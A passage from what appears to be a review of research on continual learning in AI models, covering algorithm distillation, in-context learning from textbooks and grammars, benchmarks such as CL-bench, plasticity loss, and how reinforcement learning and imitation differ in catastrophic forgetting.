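The commenter still relied on a different experiment, though with less confidence. Kirsch and colleagues multiplied the robot's sensor readings and motor commands by random matrices, using new matrices for each version of the data. Each version then looks like data from a robot whose sensors and motors are wired differently. A student can't memorise which motor to drive when a certain sensor reads high, so it has to work out the wiring from the record of what has happened so far.

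After training on scrambled Ant data alone, the student improved during use on three other simulated machines: an arm that reaches for a point, a running "cheetah" and a cart that balances a pole. The Ant histories can't have contained the answers to those tasks. Byrnes was unconvinced, partly because PPO did suspiciously badly in the comparison and the graphs didn't show scores for simple alternatives, such as a random policy. In the thesis's longer comparison with PPO, the student tended to need less experience at first but levelled off early, at what Kirsch calls "significantly lower performance".

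This is the best evidence that imitation can teach a model something more general than a set of answers. It does little to answer Byrnes's question about continued learning, because the student stopped improving long before the algorithm it had imitated did.

The variety of training tasks appears to determine which kind of learning a network picks up. In separate experiments, Kirsch trained transformers to label images from examples in the context window, and created up to about 16 million tasks by scrambling the images and labels. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them. Networks trained on more tasks used the examples to recognise which of the known tasks they were facing. Only networks trained on a great many tasks improved within the window on kinds of images they had never seen.

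One of these networks, a transformer trained only on scrambled handwritten digits, saw 99 labelled pictures of clothing and classified the next one correctly 62% of the time. An ordinary network trained on the same examples by gradient descent was correct 51% of the time. The transformer had trained on correct labels rather than on a learner's history, so it wasn't imitating a learner. But the result shows that a frozen network can apply a learning procedure it acquired in training to new material, at least for a hundred examples.

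The same commenter brought up OmniRL, which applies the idea of variety to reinforcement learning. According to *ICR-RL* (2025), a paper on a rival method, a program generates a vast number of small artificial worlds, each with random rules for what an action does and what earns a reward. A transformer then trains on records of many kinds of players in these worlds. The commenter said the trained model learns standard test problems that the program didn't generate, and that its scores rise gradually, as a real learner's would. That answers the complaint that the test tasks are too similar to the training tasks. But the commenter noted that OmniRL doesn't beat a decent PPO agent trained on the test problem itself, and it works only where there is a fixed list of situations and actions.

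### Longer histories

A longer window should help if the short one is what limits these students. In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent model with a fixed-size state. Mamba's computation grows in proportion to the length of the history, while a transformer's grows with the square of that length, so they could use windows that held a thinned-out version of a teacher's entire history.

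The four families of tasks involved a reaching arm, an arm that pushes an object to a target, a cheetah that must run at a certain speed, and an ant that must run in a certain direction. The student learned the target, speed or direction only through the reward. Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size on all four. Longer windows generally helped on the harder tasks, and on the cheetah task only the student whose window held a full history learned properly.

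Beaussant and Mounsif also plotted the teachers' final scores. The student performed close to optimally on the reaching-arm task and fell further short on the other three. When another commenter cited this paper, Byrnes replied that none of its four learning curves shows a student doing better than the teacher it had watched.

The new tasks were again similar to the old ones. The cheetah trained on 15 speeds and the Ant on 30 directions, and they were tested on other speeds and directions. On the pushing task, students with short windows performed almost as well on their first attempts as they ever did, so most of what they needed must already have been in their weights.

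### Training a network to remember

None of these students has to keep an old skill while it acquires a new one, which is half of what continual learning means. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, trained a network for this directly. It sees labelled images from task A and then labelled images from task B, and it changes some of its own weights after every example. Call those weights W_A after the first task and W_AB after both. Training minimises

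$$-\log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_A)\;-\;\log p(y_B \mid x_B; W_{AB})\;-\;\log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_{AB})$$

where *x* is a test image from one of the tasks and *y* is its correct label. The first two terms reward the network for learning each task when it arrives. The third rewards it for still knowing A after it has learned B.

Without the third term, the network's accuracy on the first task fell to about 20% after the second, no better than guessing among five labels. So networks can suffer catastrophic forgetting within their context as well as in ordinary training. As the network got better at learning new tasks, it got worse at keeping old ones, apparently because training more easily finds a procedure that overwrites earlier learning than one that preserves it.

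With the third term, the network partly learned how to learn without forgetting. Split-MNIST is a standard test in which a model learns handwritten digits two classes at a time. In the version where the network must tell all ten digits apart at the end, it reached 84.3%, compared with 79.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison and about 20% for plain gradient descent. Training on all the digits together gives nearly 100%. On two benchmarks with harder images, the network scored 68.3% and 61.5% on reduced versions, while the leading methods score between 81% and 88% on the full versions. Irie and colleagues also saw its accuracy on old tasks decline gradually as more tasks arrived.

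Byrnes can accept all of this without giving up his main claim, because the network learned from correct labels rather than by imitating a learner, and some of its weights kept changing during use. The method resembles the compromise that Byrnes and Wyeth reached, except that training optimized the learning rule for performance rather than for matching a teacher. The result is stronger evidence against his broader claim that no kind of meta-learning can teach a model to keep learning, but so far it covers only a handful of short tasks.

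*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) tests the broader claim more directly. The model keeps a transcript of all its earlier episodes in the context window, and RL trains it to do better from one episode to the next. Its weights don't change during use.

### Has anyone run the test?

The closest example is the commenter's LSTM, which was still learning at pull 100 of a bandit task although its recordings ended after 50 pulls. In a sense, its teacher's histories did end early, but the teacher would have kept using the same strategy, so the student had no better one to discover. Even learning past the end of the recordings may not be reliable, since Lin and colleagues' transformers did poorly on runs longer than their recordings.

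| Study | Tasks kept out of training | Did the student pass its teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| Laskin and colleagues | New goals in the same rooms; slot machines with the payouts moved | No. It learned faster but ended slightly lower |
| Kirsch, on robot control | Different simulated machines | No. It ended well below PPO |
| OmniRL | Standard problems unlike the generated worlds | No, according to the commenter who cited it |
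| Beaussant and Mounsif | New targets, speeds and directions | No. It came close on one task out of four |
| A commenter's LSTM | Pulls 51 to 100 | Not tested. It kept learning beyond the histories |
| Irie and colleagues | New sets of images | It had no teacher. It beat hand-written algorithms on Split-MNIST |

None of these studies trained a student on shortened histories and then checked whether it surpassed the best play in them, and no one in the discussion of Byrnes's essay named a study that did. Byrnes takes the lack of reported successes as evidence, arguing that researchers whose student had discovered a clever strategy unknown to its teacher would have made that the focus of their paper. This is a fair point about published results, but it is weaker evidence of what a test with shortened histories would find, since most of these experiments gave the student little or no chance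 to surpass its teacher.

In their July 2026 survey, Run and Ding observe that many evaluations still measure performance on held-out tasks or average improvement with longer prompts. They want tests of whether a student recovers when its environment changes and ignores experience that no longer applies. Such tests would be useful measures of continual learning, but a student could pass them without outperforming its teacher.

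One recent study does start from imperfect teachers. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) gives each recorded action a weight of

$$e^{A/\eta}$$

where *A* is how much better the action turns out than the teacher's average in that situation, and η controls how strongly this counts. Good actions therefore count for more in training than bad ones. A student trained this way might well beat its teacher, but the reward would deserve part of the credit, as it does with the robots trained by RECAP. To test imitation alone, researchers would have to leave the weighting out.

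Byrnes calls the truncated test "a really easy experiment". Another commenter, who had started studying what goes on inside these students and then given up, thought the test would be hard to do well and expensive because it needs so many complete histories of RL training. The cost looks manageable for small robots. Beaussant and Mounsif ran all their experiments on one type of consumer graphics card, and a truncated version could reuse their data with the later part of each history deleted. Their Ant would be suitable because, if the histories stopped while the teachers still walked badly, a student could find the right direction from the reward but would have to discover a better way of walking for itself.

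## Experiments that give a fixed model new material to learn from

The students in algorithm distillation had to learn only a few facts during use, such as where a goal was or how a robot was wired. Byrnes's claims about language models concern whole bodies of ideas, which he thinks a model can use fluently only if they are in its weights. He imagines a model that knows nothing of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices (rectangular tables of numbers).

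### A model without linear algebra

Developers would train this model only on texts from before linear algebra existed, or on modern data with linear algebra and everything that builds on it removed. They would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the context window and set hard problems that the books don't answer, including some that extend the theory. Byrnes predicts the model would fail.

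Byrnes's reason is that the concepts of linear algebra are explained in terms of one another. A typical textbook sentence is that multiplying a matrix by an "elementary matrix" has the same effect as a "row operation". Someone who knows none of these terms learns nothing from it, and looking them up leads to more sentences of the same kind. A student overcomes this with weeks or months of study, but Byrnes thinks a model with fixed weights would run out of layers before it reached the advanced ideas.

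He doesn't think it would help to add the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create the subject in the nineteenth century. Even if the student could send her own finished notes back to herself before the course began, they wouldn't save her much time.

The commenter who argued that a model could write explanations suited to itself agreed that current models would fail this test, but thought it plausible that further scaling would let them pass. They said that learning from such explanations might be messy and very inefficient, but that people were inefficient too, and described linear algebra as mostly a handful of important contributions. They also doubted that a model would need to pass such a test to automate AI research, because statistics and machine learning already have well-developed concepts.

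Nobody has run the experiment, according to Byrnes. It would require training a large model from scratch on data filtered to remove much of modern physics, statistics and computer science. A failure would be hard to interpret, since a model trained without that material might be worse at mathematics in general. It is much cheaper to give existing models something they can't have seen in training.

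### Amodei on longer context windows

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, the head of Anthropic, when an AI system would learn a job the way Patel's video editors do, by getting to know his taste and his audience over many months. Amodei replied that the broad knowledge models already get from training, together with in-context learning, might be enough for a "country of geniuses in a data center". He compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term", and said that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning.

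Amodei also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning in a single model within a year or two, and he named longer context as one of several possible ways. His argument depends heavily on how much the model already knows, whereas Byrnes sealed his imaginary data centre for 100 years so that existing knowledge would no longer be enough.

Patel said that context windows had grown from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but not much since, and that people notice models getting worse when the context is very long. He suggested that six months of learning might take 10 or 100 million tokens. The lower figure is about right for reading alone, since someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads 15 million words in 125 working days. Amodei called this an engineering problem, not a research problem. He said that models may do worse on contexts longer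 than those they trained on, and that storing the activations for a long text takes a lot of memory.

They also disagreed about what to conclude from programming. Amodei said that a new employee might need six months to understand a codebase that a model reads into its context. Patel thought programming was a special case, because much of what a programmer has to learn is already written down in the codebase, and he wasn't sure how many other jobs have anything like it.

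A longer context window wouldn't answer Byrnes's objection, because a few textbooks already fit in current ones. A 500-page grammar book, for example, has about 100,000 words.

### Learning Kalamang from one book

That grammar book describes Kalamang, a newly documented language that was missing from the models' training data. In the benchmark *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues put the book in a model's context window and had the model translate between Kalamang and English. They reported that models could learn to do this, and the models seemed to have learned the language from a description of it.

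Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested which part of the book helps a model translate. They separated its example sentences and word pairs, which come with English translations, from its grammar explanations. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash either part or the whole book and had it translate 100 test sentences. The scores below use chrF++, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much a translation's characters and words overlap with those of a reference translation.

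| Material in the context window | Length (words, roughly) | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The model translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. It scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book when translating into Kalamang, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues laid the examples out more clearly, with a grammatical label for each part of a word. The explanations alone roughly doubled the scores, but a word list one-ninth as long raised them more. Across all the prompts, the score depended on how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt, and the explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the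 words they contained.

Explanations from a grammar book made Gemini worse at translating into Guarani, which it could already do a little. It scored 26.6 with no help, 25.8 with the book's examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with the explanations alone.

Byrnes might expect this pattern, in which a model matches up examples but can't apply a new system of rules. However, the explanations use the ordinary vocabulary of linguistics, which Gemini had already learned in training, so unfamiliar concepts can't have been the main obstacle. Tanzer and colleagues had also noted that the book was written to describe the language, not to teach it. And Aycock and colleagues chose Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, over a larger version because of the cost.

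Gemini also made some use of grammar when the task called for it. Aycock and colleagues tested whether it could tell real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones and label the parts of words. They gave it the examples along with a list of the language's general features, such as word order, taken from a database. With the list, it did up to 3% better at spotting real sentences than with the examples alone. With both, it labelled 46.1% of word parts correctly, compared with 45.4% for the examples alone, 40.1% for the whole book and 21.0% for the explanations alone. The gains from adding the list are small, but the form of the information clearly mattered.

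### The same sentences in the window or in the weights

If Byrnes is right that understanding has to be in the weights, fine-tuning on the Kalamang sentences should work better than putting them in the context window. Aycock and colleagues tried both with the book's roughly 1,200 sentence pairs.

| Model and method | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, pairs in context | 26.6 | 33.1 |
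| NLLB, a small translation model, fine-tuned on the pairs | 34.2 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat version), pairs in context | 7.3 | 22.9 |
| Same, pairs with grammatical labels in context | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the pairs | 18.5 | 23.0 |
| Same, plus labelled pairs in context | 28.8 | 33.1 |

Neither fine-tuning nor providing the data in context was consistently better. For translation into Kalamang, fine-tuning Llama worked much better than giving it the plain pairs in context, but slightly worse than giving it the labelled pairs, and combining both methods worked best. Gemini did clearly better with context, scoring 6 to 12 points lower when Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned it on the pairs than when they gave it the same data in context.

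They suspect that Gemini's performance suffered because its developers had already trained it so thoroughly to follow instructions. Brief fine-tuning is also a poor substitute for pretraining on a language, which is closer to what Byrnes means by knowledge in the weights. Even so, the results count against the idea that putting material in the context window is always worse than training it into the weights.

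What a model learns in its context window does not last. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that models often learn a new task well in context, but that there is no general method for retaining what they learned beyond that context.

### Invented laws and altered mathematics

Translation depends heavily on vocabulary, so it is a weak test of whether a model can take in new ideas. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used more varied material. Experts prepared 500 contexts, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. They invented some, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. For others, they altered real material, for instance by changing mathematical definitions, or chose documents too recent or obscure for models to know well.

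Ten models attempted 1,899 tasks based on these contexts. Each task has a checklist averaging 16.6 requirements, and a model solves the task only if its answer meets all of them. GPT-5.1 graded the answers. Human annotators reviewed 100 of its judgements and found more than 90% of them accurate.

Without the contexts, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With them, GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. The claim that a model can't use what exists only in its context window is therefore false if read literally. But Byrnes's claim is about fluent use of new concepts, and much of this material combines familiar ones, such as the precedents and legal principles in a fictional country's legal system. Dou and colleagues similarly describe the knowledge as new but the reasoning abilities as the model's own.

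The tasks closest to linear algebra involve unfamiliar mathematical systems, and most models solved fewer than 15% of them. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Those tasks usually required looking up an explicit provision and applying it.

In another group of tasks, the model gets data or a simulated environment and has to work out the underlying pattern. This group is the closest to open-ended learning, because nobody tells the model the new idea. The models solved about 12% of these tasks on average. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of those based on experimental data but only 16.8% of those based on observational records. The first result is better than its overall score, so finding a law in data wasn't always harder for it than applying a stated one.

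### Mostly right answers

All-or-nothing marking makes the models look worse than they are. A model with an independent 95% chance of meeting each requirement would solve only 42% of tasks with 17 requirements. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76.01% of the individual requirements but solved 22.55% of the tasks.

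In one example, a model has to look for anomalies in a log of events. Its 40,000 tokens of documentation include a rule that a skipped event number must be reported with one exact phrase. A model that notices the missing number but words its report differently fails the task. GPT-5.1 missed exactly one requirement in 281 tasks, and in 75.3% of these the requirement was a local rule about form or procedure, not a fact. Such rules make up at least 55.4% of all requirements, so they would account for many of the misses even if they were no harder to meet than the others.

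The context contains nearly all of these rules, but the user's question hints at fewer than a quarter of them. Zhong and colleagues therefore had the model first list the rules its answer had to follow, then write the answer, check it against the list and correct it. This raised GPT-5.1's score to 28.14%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.14% to 22.31%, and that of the smaller Qwen3.5-27B from 14.14% to 19.42%. Twelve existing methods, such as searching the context for relevant passages or having the model criticise its own draft, had raised GPT-5.1's score by less than a point at best. General criticism with the same amount of computing gave no improvement, and giving the model a list from a different task produced worse results than giving it no list.

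This is a modest working example of what Byrnes's critic proposed. The model writes text that makes its context easier for later passes to use, and its weights stay the same. But the model could already understand the rules once it had picked them out, whereas Byrnes is concerned with ideas that it can't yet understand. Dou and colleagues' analysis suggests that the model may have misunderstood some of the material. They found that GPT-5.1 had ignored something in the context in 55.3% of its failures and misapplied something in 61.5% (many failures involved both).

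Dou and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

### Hours of reading and years of learning

The average CL-bench input is 10,400 tokens long, which a person could read in about half an hour. The longest would take a little over three hours, and the Kalamang grammar nearly seven. Understanding the material might take days, but Byrnes's argument is about what people learn over months and years. A high score on these tests therefore wouldn't show that a model could keep learning for that long. The low scores don't rule it out, since many of them result from models overlooking instructions.

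Dou and colleagues found that every model they examined solved fewer tasks as inputs got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 declined the most, by over 20% between the shortest inputs and the longest. That fits the complaints Patel mentioned, although the tasks with longer inputs may also have been harder.

Newer benchmarks have expanded the range of material more than the length of the learning. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test with 405 tasks based on everyday messages, scattered notes and activity records. *CLBench-V* adds images, and the best of six models scored 0.2847 overall. One model was best at learning the new knowledge and another at applying it.

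Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* comes closer to continual learning because it measures whether systems benefit from earlier tasks. It has 301 tasks in six sequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain in-context learning leads the 12 systems on its leaderboard, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model running inside Claude Code, a programming agent, scored 0.185. Both had an average gain of 0.241, so Claude Code cost more to run without producing more learning.

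None of these tests isolates the effect of building one new idea on another. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Researchers could test this in a model without years' worth of material by inventing a formal system and writing several textbooks of equal length for it, each with more layers of definitions that build on earlier ones. If Byrnes is right, scores should collapse once there are too many layers to work through in a single forward pass, and letting the model write notes shouldn't help. If his critic is right, good enough notes should recover at least some of the loss.

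## Experiments that keep updating the weights

If a model can't absorb a new subject with frozen weights, its developers could go on training it after release, but they seldom do. According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), when a lot of new data has built up, developers usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, this can cost millions of dollars. Continuing to train the old network would be cheaper, but the network may forget what it knew, and after long enough it may also get worse at learning.

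### How new training erases old skills

A tiny invented network shows how catastrophic forgetting comes about. It has two weights and computes

$$w_1 a + w_2 b$$

from two input numbers, *a* and *b*. Its old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), which it does with both weights at 1. Its new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Since *b* is 0, the second weight has no effect on the new example, so gradient descent changes only the first weight and stops when it reaches 3. The network now outputs 4 on the old task. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but training had no reason to look for them because the loss included nothing about the old one. If the old example had stayed in the training data, gradient descent would have found them.

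Keeping old examples in the data is called replay. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026), a robotics benchmark paper, lists three other kinds of remedy. Regularization penalises changes that might damage old skills, parameter isolation reserves different weights for different tasks, and architectural expansion adds new weights as tasks arrive.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

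A network that has lost plasticity has trouble learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. To measure this, Dohare and colleagues turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of equally difficult tasks. They trained a network to tell two categories apart, such as stop signs and school buses, tested it, and then moved on to another pair. Networks scored up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which can't learn its own features, and some did worse.

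Reinforcement learning also got worse with prolonged training. PPO, the teacher algorithm in Kirsch's experiments, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk while the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. It did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing every episode. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can evidently stop learning if it runs for long enough, although Byrnes treats such algorithms as examples of real continual learning.

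Most units in these networks had become dormant, and the weights of the PPO network had kept growing. Dohare and colleagues therefore tried continual backpropagation, which is ordinary training that also resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at each step. This kept the image networks learning for as long as the experiments ran. A penalty on large weights also worked for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, and the robot did best with both methods. Some popular techniques, including the Adam optimizer and dropout, made the problem worse.

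Language models lose plasticity as well, though slowly. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each language at a time. After every full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, measured how quickly it learned, and threw the copy away. At first, practice with other languages made Vietnamese easier for most of the models, but eventually it made Vietnamese harder. The decline began after one cycle in a model with 12 million weights and after seven in a model with 83 million. The onset roughly follows

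$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269}$$

where *P* is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary, and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline sets in. Doubling the size of a model delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. A model with a billion weights would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion.

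The largest model in the experiment had only 314 million weights, so these forecasts extrapolate a long way. The changes were also small, as that model became a little over 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before the trend reversed. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so sudden switches of language aren't the cause. Forgetting looks like the more urgent problem for a large model that has to learn while in use, since a single round of fine-tuning can cause it.

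### Imitation and reinforcement learning at equal skill

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets when it learns a new task by imitation versus by RL. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot model, to pick up a can in simulation. For RL they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score better than the others. The reward depended only on whether an attempt succeeded. To measure forgetting, they tested the language model on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

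A model trained cautiously learns little and forgets little, so comparing a single RL run with a single imitation run could mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best retention each method achieved at each level of new skill. The RL models learned the new tasks and kept nearly all their old abilities, while the imitation models reached the same level only by losing old abilities. The difference was largest in maths, where even a small improvement from imitation came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

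The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one on questions from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}} \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

Here π₀ gives the original model's probability for each answer *y* to a question *x*, and π gives the fine-tuned model's. The result is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it grows as answers that used to be likely become unlikely. It is a surprising predictor because calculating it requires nothing from the old tasks.

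Training language models is expensive, so Shenfeld and colleagues studied the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting mainly in a small network trained to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counts as correct. The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and they measured forgetting by how much worse it became at this. In this toy task, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models it accounted for 71%. The distance the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the toy task, depending on how they measured distance.

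A made-up example shows why RL tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose the network sees a 4 and answers "4" with probability 0.6, "8" with 0.2 and "9" with 0.2. RL rewards both even answers equally and discourages "9", so the network ends up near 0.75 for "4" and 0.25 for "8". An imitator whose teacher labels every even digit "8" ends up saying "8" every time. Both networks are always right, but the KL divergence from the original model is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 for the RL network and ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 for the imitator. (These figures put the new model first in the formula. The other order gives infinity for a perfect network, because it never says "9", but the two orders predicted forgetting almost equally well in the experiments.) Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this kind of RL converges to the perfect solution closest to the original model.

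### The same objective with better data

If staying close to the original model preserves old skills, imitation should preserve them too when its examples are close to what the model would have produced. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate the set of correct labels with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. A network trained to imitate those labels forgot even less than one trained with RL. When they trained a model to imitate the answers of an RL-trained model, it retained as much as the RL-trained model had. The imitation objective was the same throughout, so the severe forgetting must have come from the data.

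A further experiment on the chemistry questions tested which part of RL reduces forgetting. RL trains on the model's own answers, known as on-policy data, and also lowers the probability of wrong answers. A model trained to imitate only its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO. A model trained on other models' answers, including wrong ones to avoid, forgot roughly as much as one trained by ordinary imitation. The on-policy data therefore protected the old skills, rather than the training against wrong answers.

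*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with four Llama and Qwen models. The models trained by imitation copied correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows results for the two largest of the four, in percentage points. A negative loss means a slight improvement.

| Model and new task | Gain from imitation | Loss on other tasks | Gain from RL | Loss on other tasks |
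|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

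They also varied how recent the model's own answers were. Training on correct answers the model gave before fine-tuning still caused severe forgetting. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model learned the task as well as it did from the larger model's answers and forgot little or nothing. Imitation can therefore cause nearly as little forgetting as RL if the model imitates a recent version of itself.

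The failure with old answers is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a model's own correct answers follow the distribution closest to that model among those that are always correct, so imitating them should cause the least forgetting. But the proof is about the distribution the answers come from, and a network trained hard on a handful of samples per question may learn a different one.

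Chen, Razin and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. That figure combines tasks with divergences below 1 and tasks with divergences above 1,000, which could hide a stronger relationship within each task. But even on a single task, a smaller divergence sometimes came with more forgetting. When the smallest Llama model learned general knowledge, imitating its own old answers produced a smaller divergence than imitating the larger model (39 against 48), but its scores on other tasks fell further (34.6 points against 28.9). A large divergence is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

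These findings suggest that the imitation objective isn't responsible for much of the problem, but they don't help someone who wants to keep a model up to date by having it imitate people. Human writing is not on-policy data, and an expert's answer to a new kind of question may be one the model would rarely give.

### When RL forgets too

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, suspected that earlier tests had been too easy because similar material may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads both images and text, on five tasks in sequence: questions from medical books, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. The tasks came from datasets published in 2025, and the model had done poorly on them beforehand.

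The model trained by imitation averaged 62.8% accuracy on each task right after learning it, and 40.3% across all five tasks at the end. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3% to 48.5%. As in the earlier experiments, RL forgot less than imitation, here about half as much, but its loss of about 11 points over five tasks is much larger than the negligible losses in those experiments. After the five tasks, the GRPO model also did worse on general benchmarks, averaging 53.1% against 59.5% for the original model.

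Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that KL divergence on the new task is a good guide to forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar. They prove a bound that uses the old task instead:

$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

*B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and *D̄* is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. The bound is loose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers can have 1,000 tokens, even an average divergence of 0.0001 per token allows accuracy to fall by 22 points. But the bound does show that a learner should keep *D̄* small, which it can't measure directly if it has thrown away its old data.

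One workaround is to record which weights moved most during each task and penalise later changes to them. With this penalty, an RL method called GSPO ended at 67.3% instead of 55.9%. Protecting an equally large random set of weights gave only 56.2%. After five tasks the model had lost 2.4 points without keeping any old examples, but nobody knows whether the penalty would still work after 50 or 500 tasks.

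### Imitating new skills while rehearsing old ones

Replaying the model's own answers makes it forget much less when it learns a sequence of tasks by imitation. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to imitate labelled answers for eight tasks in turn, including Python code completion, meeting summaries and simplified German news. By the end, its scores on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 13.9 points. Mixing in stored examples of the old tasks, equal to 1% of the new data, reduced the drop to 4.3 points.

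The researchers then kept the old questions but replaced the stored answers. After each task, the current model answered the old questions, and only its best answers went into the next round of training. That cut the loss to 2.3 points, or to 0.65 with a 10% share of replay. Replaying the model's worst answers did more harm than replaying the stored ones, so the answers have to be both good and the model's own. A version without a grader kept the answers the model was most confident in and lost only 2.1 points. A model's own confidence may therefore be enough to preserve its existing skills, though the new skills still came from labelled answers.

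Self-distillation makes the new training data on-policy too. It uses two copies of the model: a teacher that sees extra material, such as a demonstration or a correct solution, and a student that doesn't. The student attempts the task, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token. One such method, SDFT, learns from demonstrations, so it is a form of imitation in which the model first restates the demonstrator's behaviour in its own words. In the comparison by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, SDFT lost only 1.0 point on old tasks. Its final average was 61.2%, against 65.5% for their own method, and the whole difference came from SDFT's poor meeting summaries.

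A related method, SDPO, learns from feedback and did much worse. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model on maths, science, tool use and programming in turn. After the first stage, the model scored 56.4% on competition maths, compared with 44.7% when trained with GRPO. After the other three stages, its maths score had fallen to 34.4%, and its accuracy at tool use was 9.9%. The GRPO model finished above its starting level in every category. In another version of SDPO, the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step. That model's scores collapsed to near zero after the third stage and stayed there.

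Wang and colleagues blame a feedback loop. The teacher's probabilities contain patterns of formatting and reasoning that are unrelated to correctness. The student copies these patterns at every token, the teacher drifts towards the student, and the patterns grow stronger. In a maths-only test, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%. The student trained on its own attempts throughout, so on-policy data isn't enough if the teacher provides a poor target.

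### Robots that receive new demonstrations in sequence

In continual imitation, a robot receives demonstrations of one task after another and has to keep the earlier skills. Researchers usually test this on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that differ in their goals, objects and layouts.

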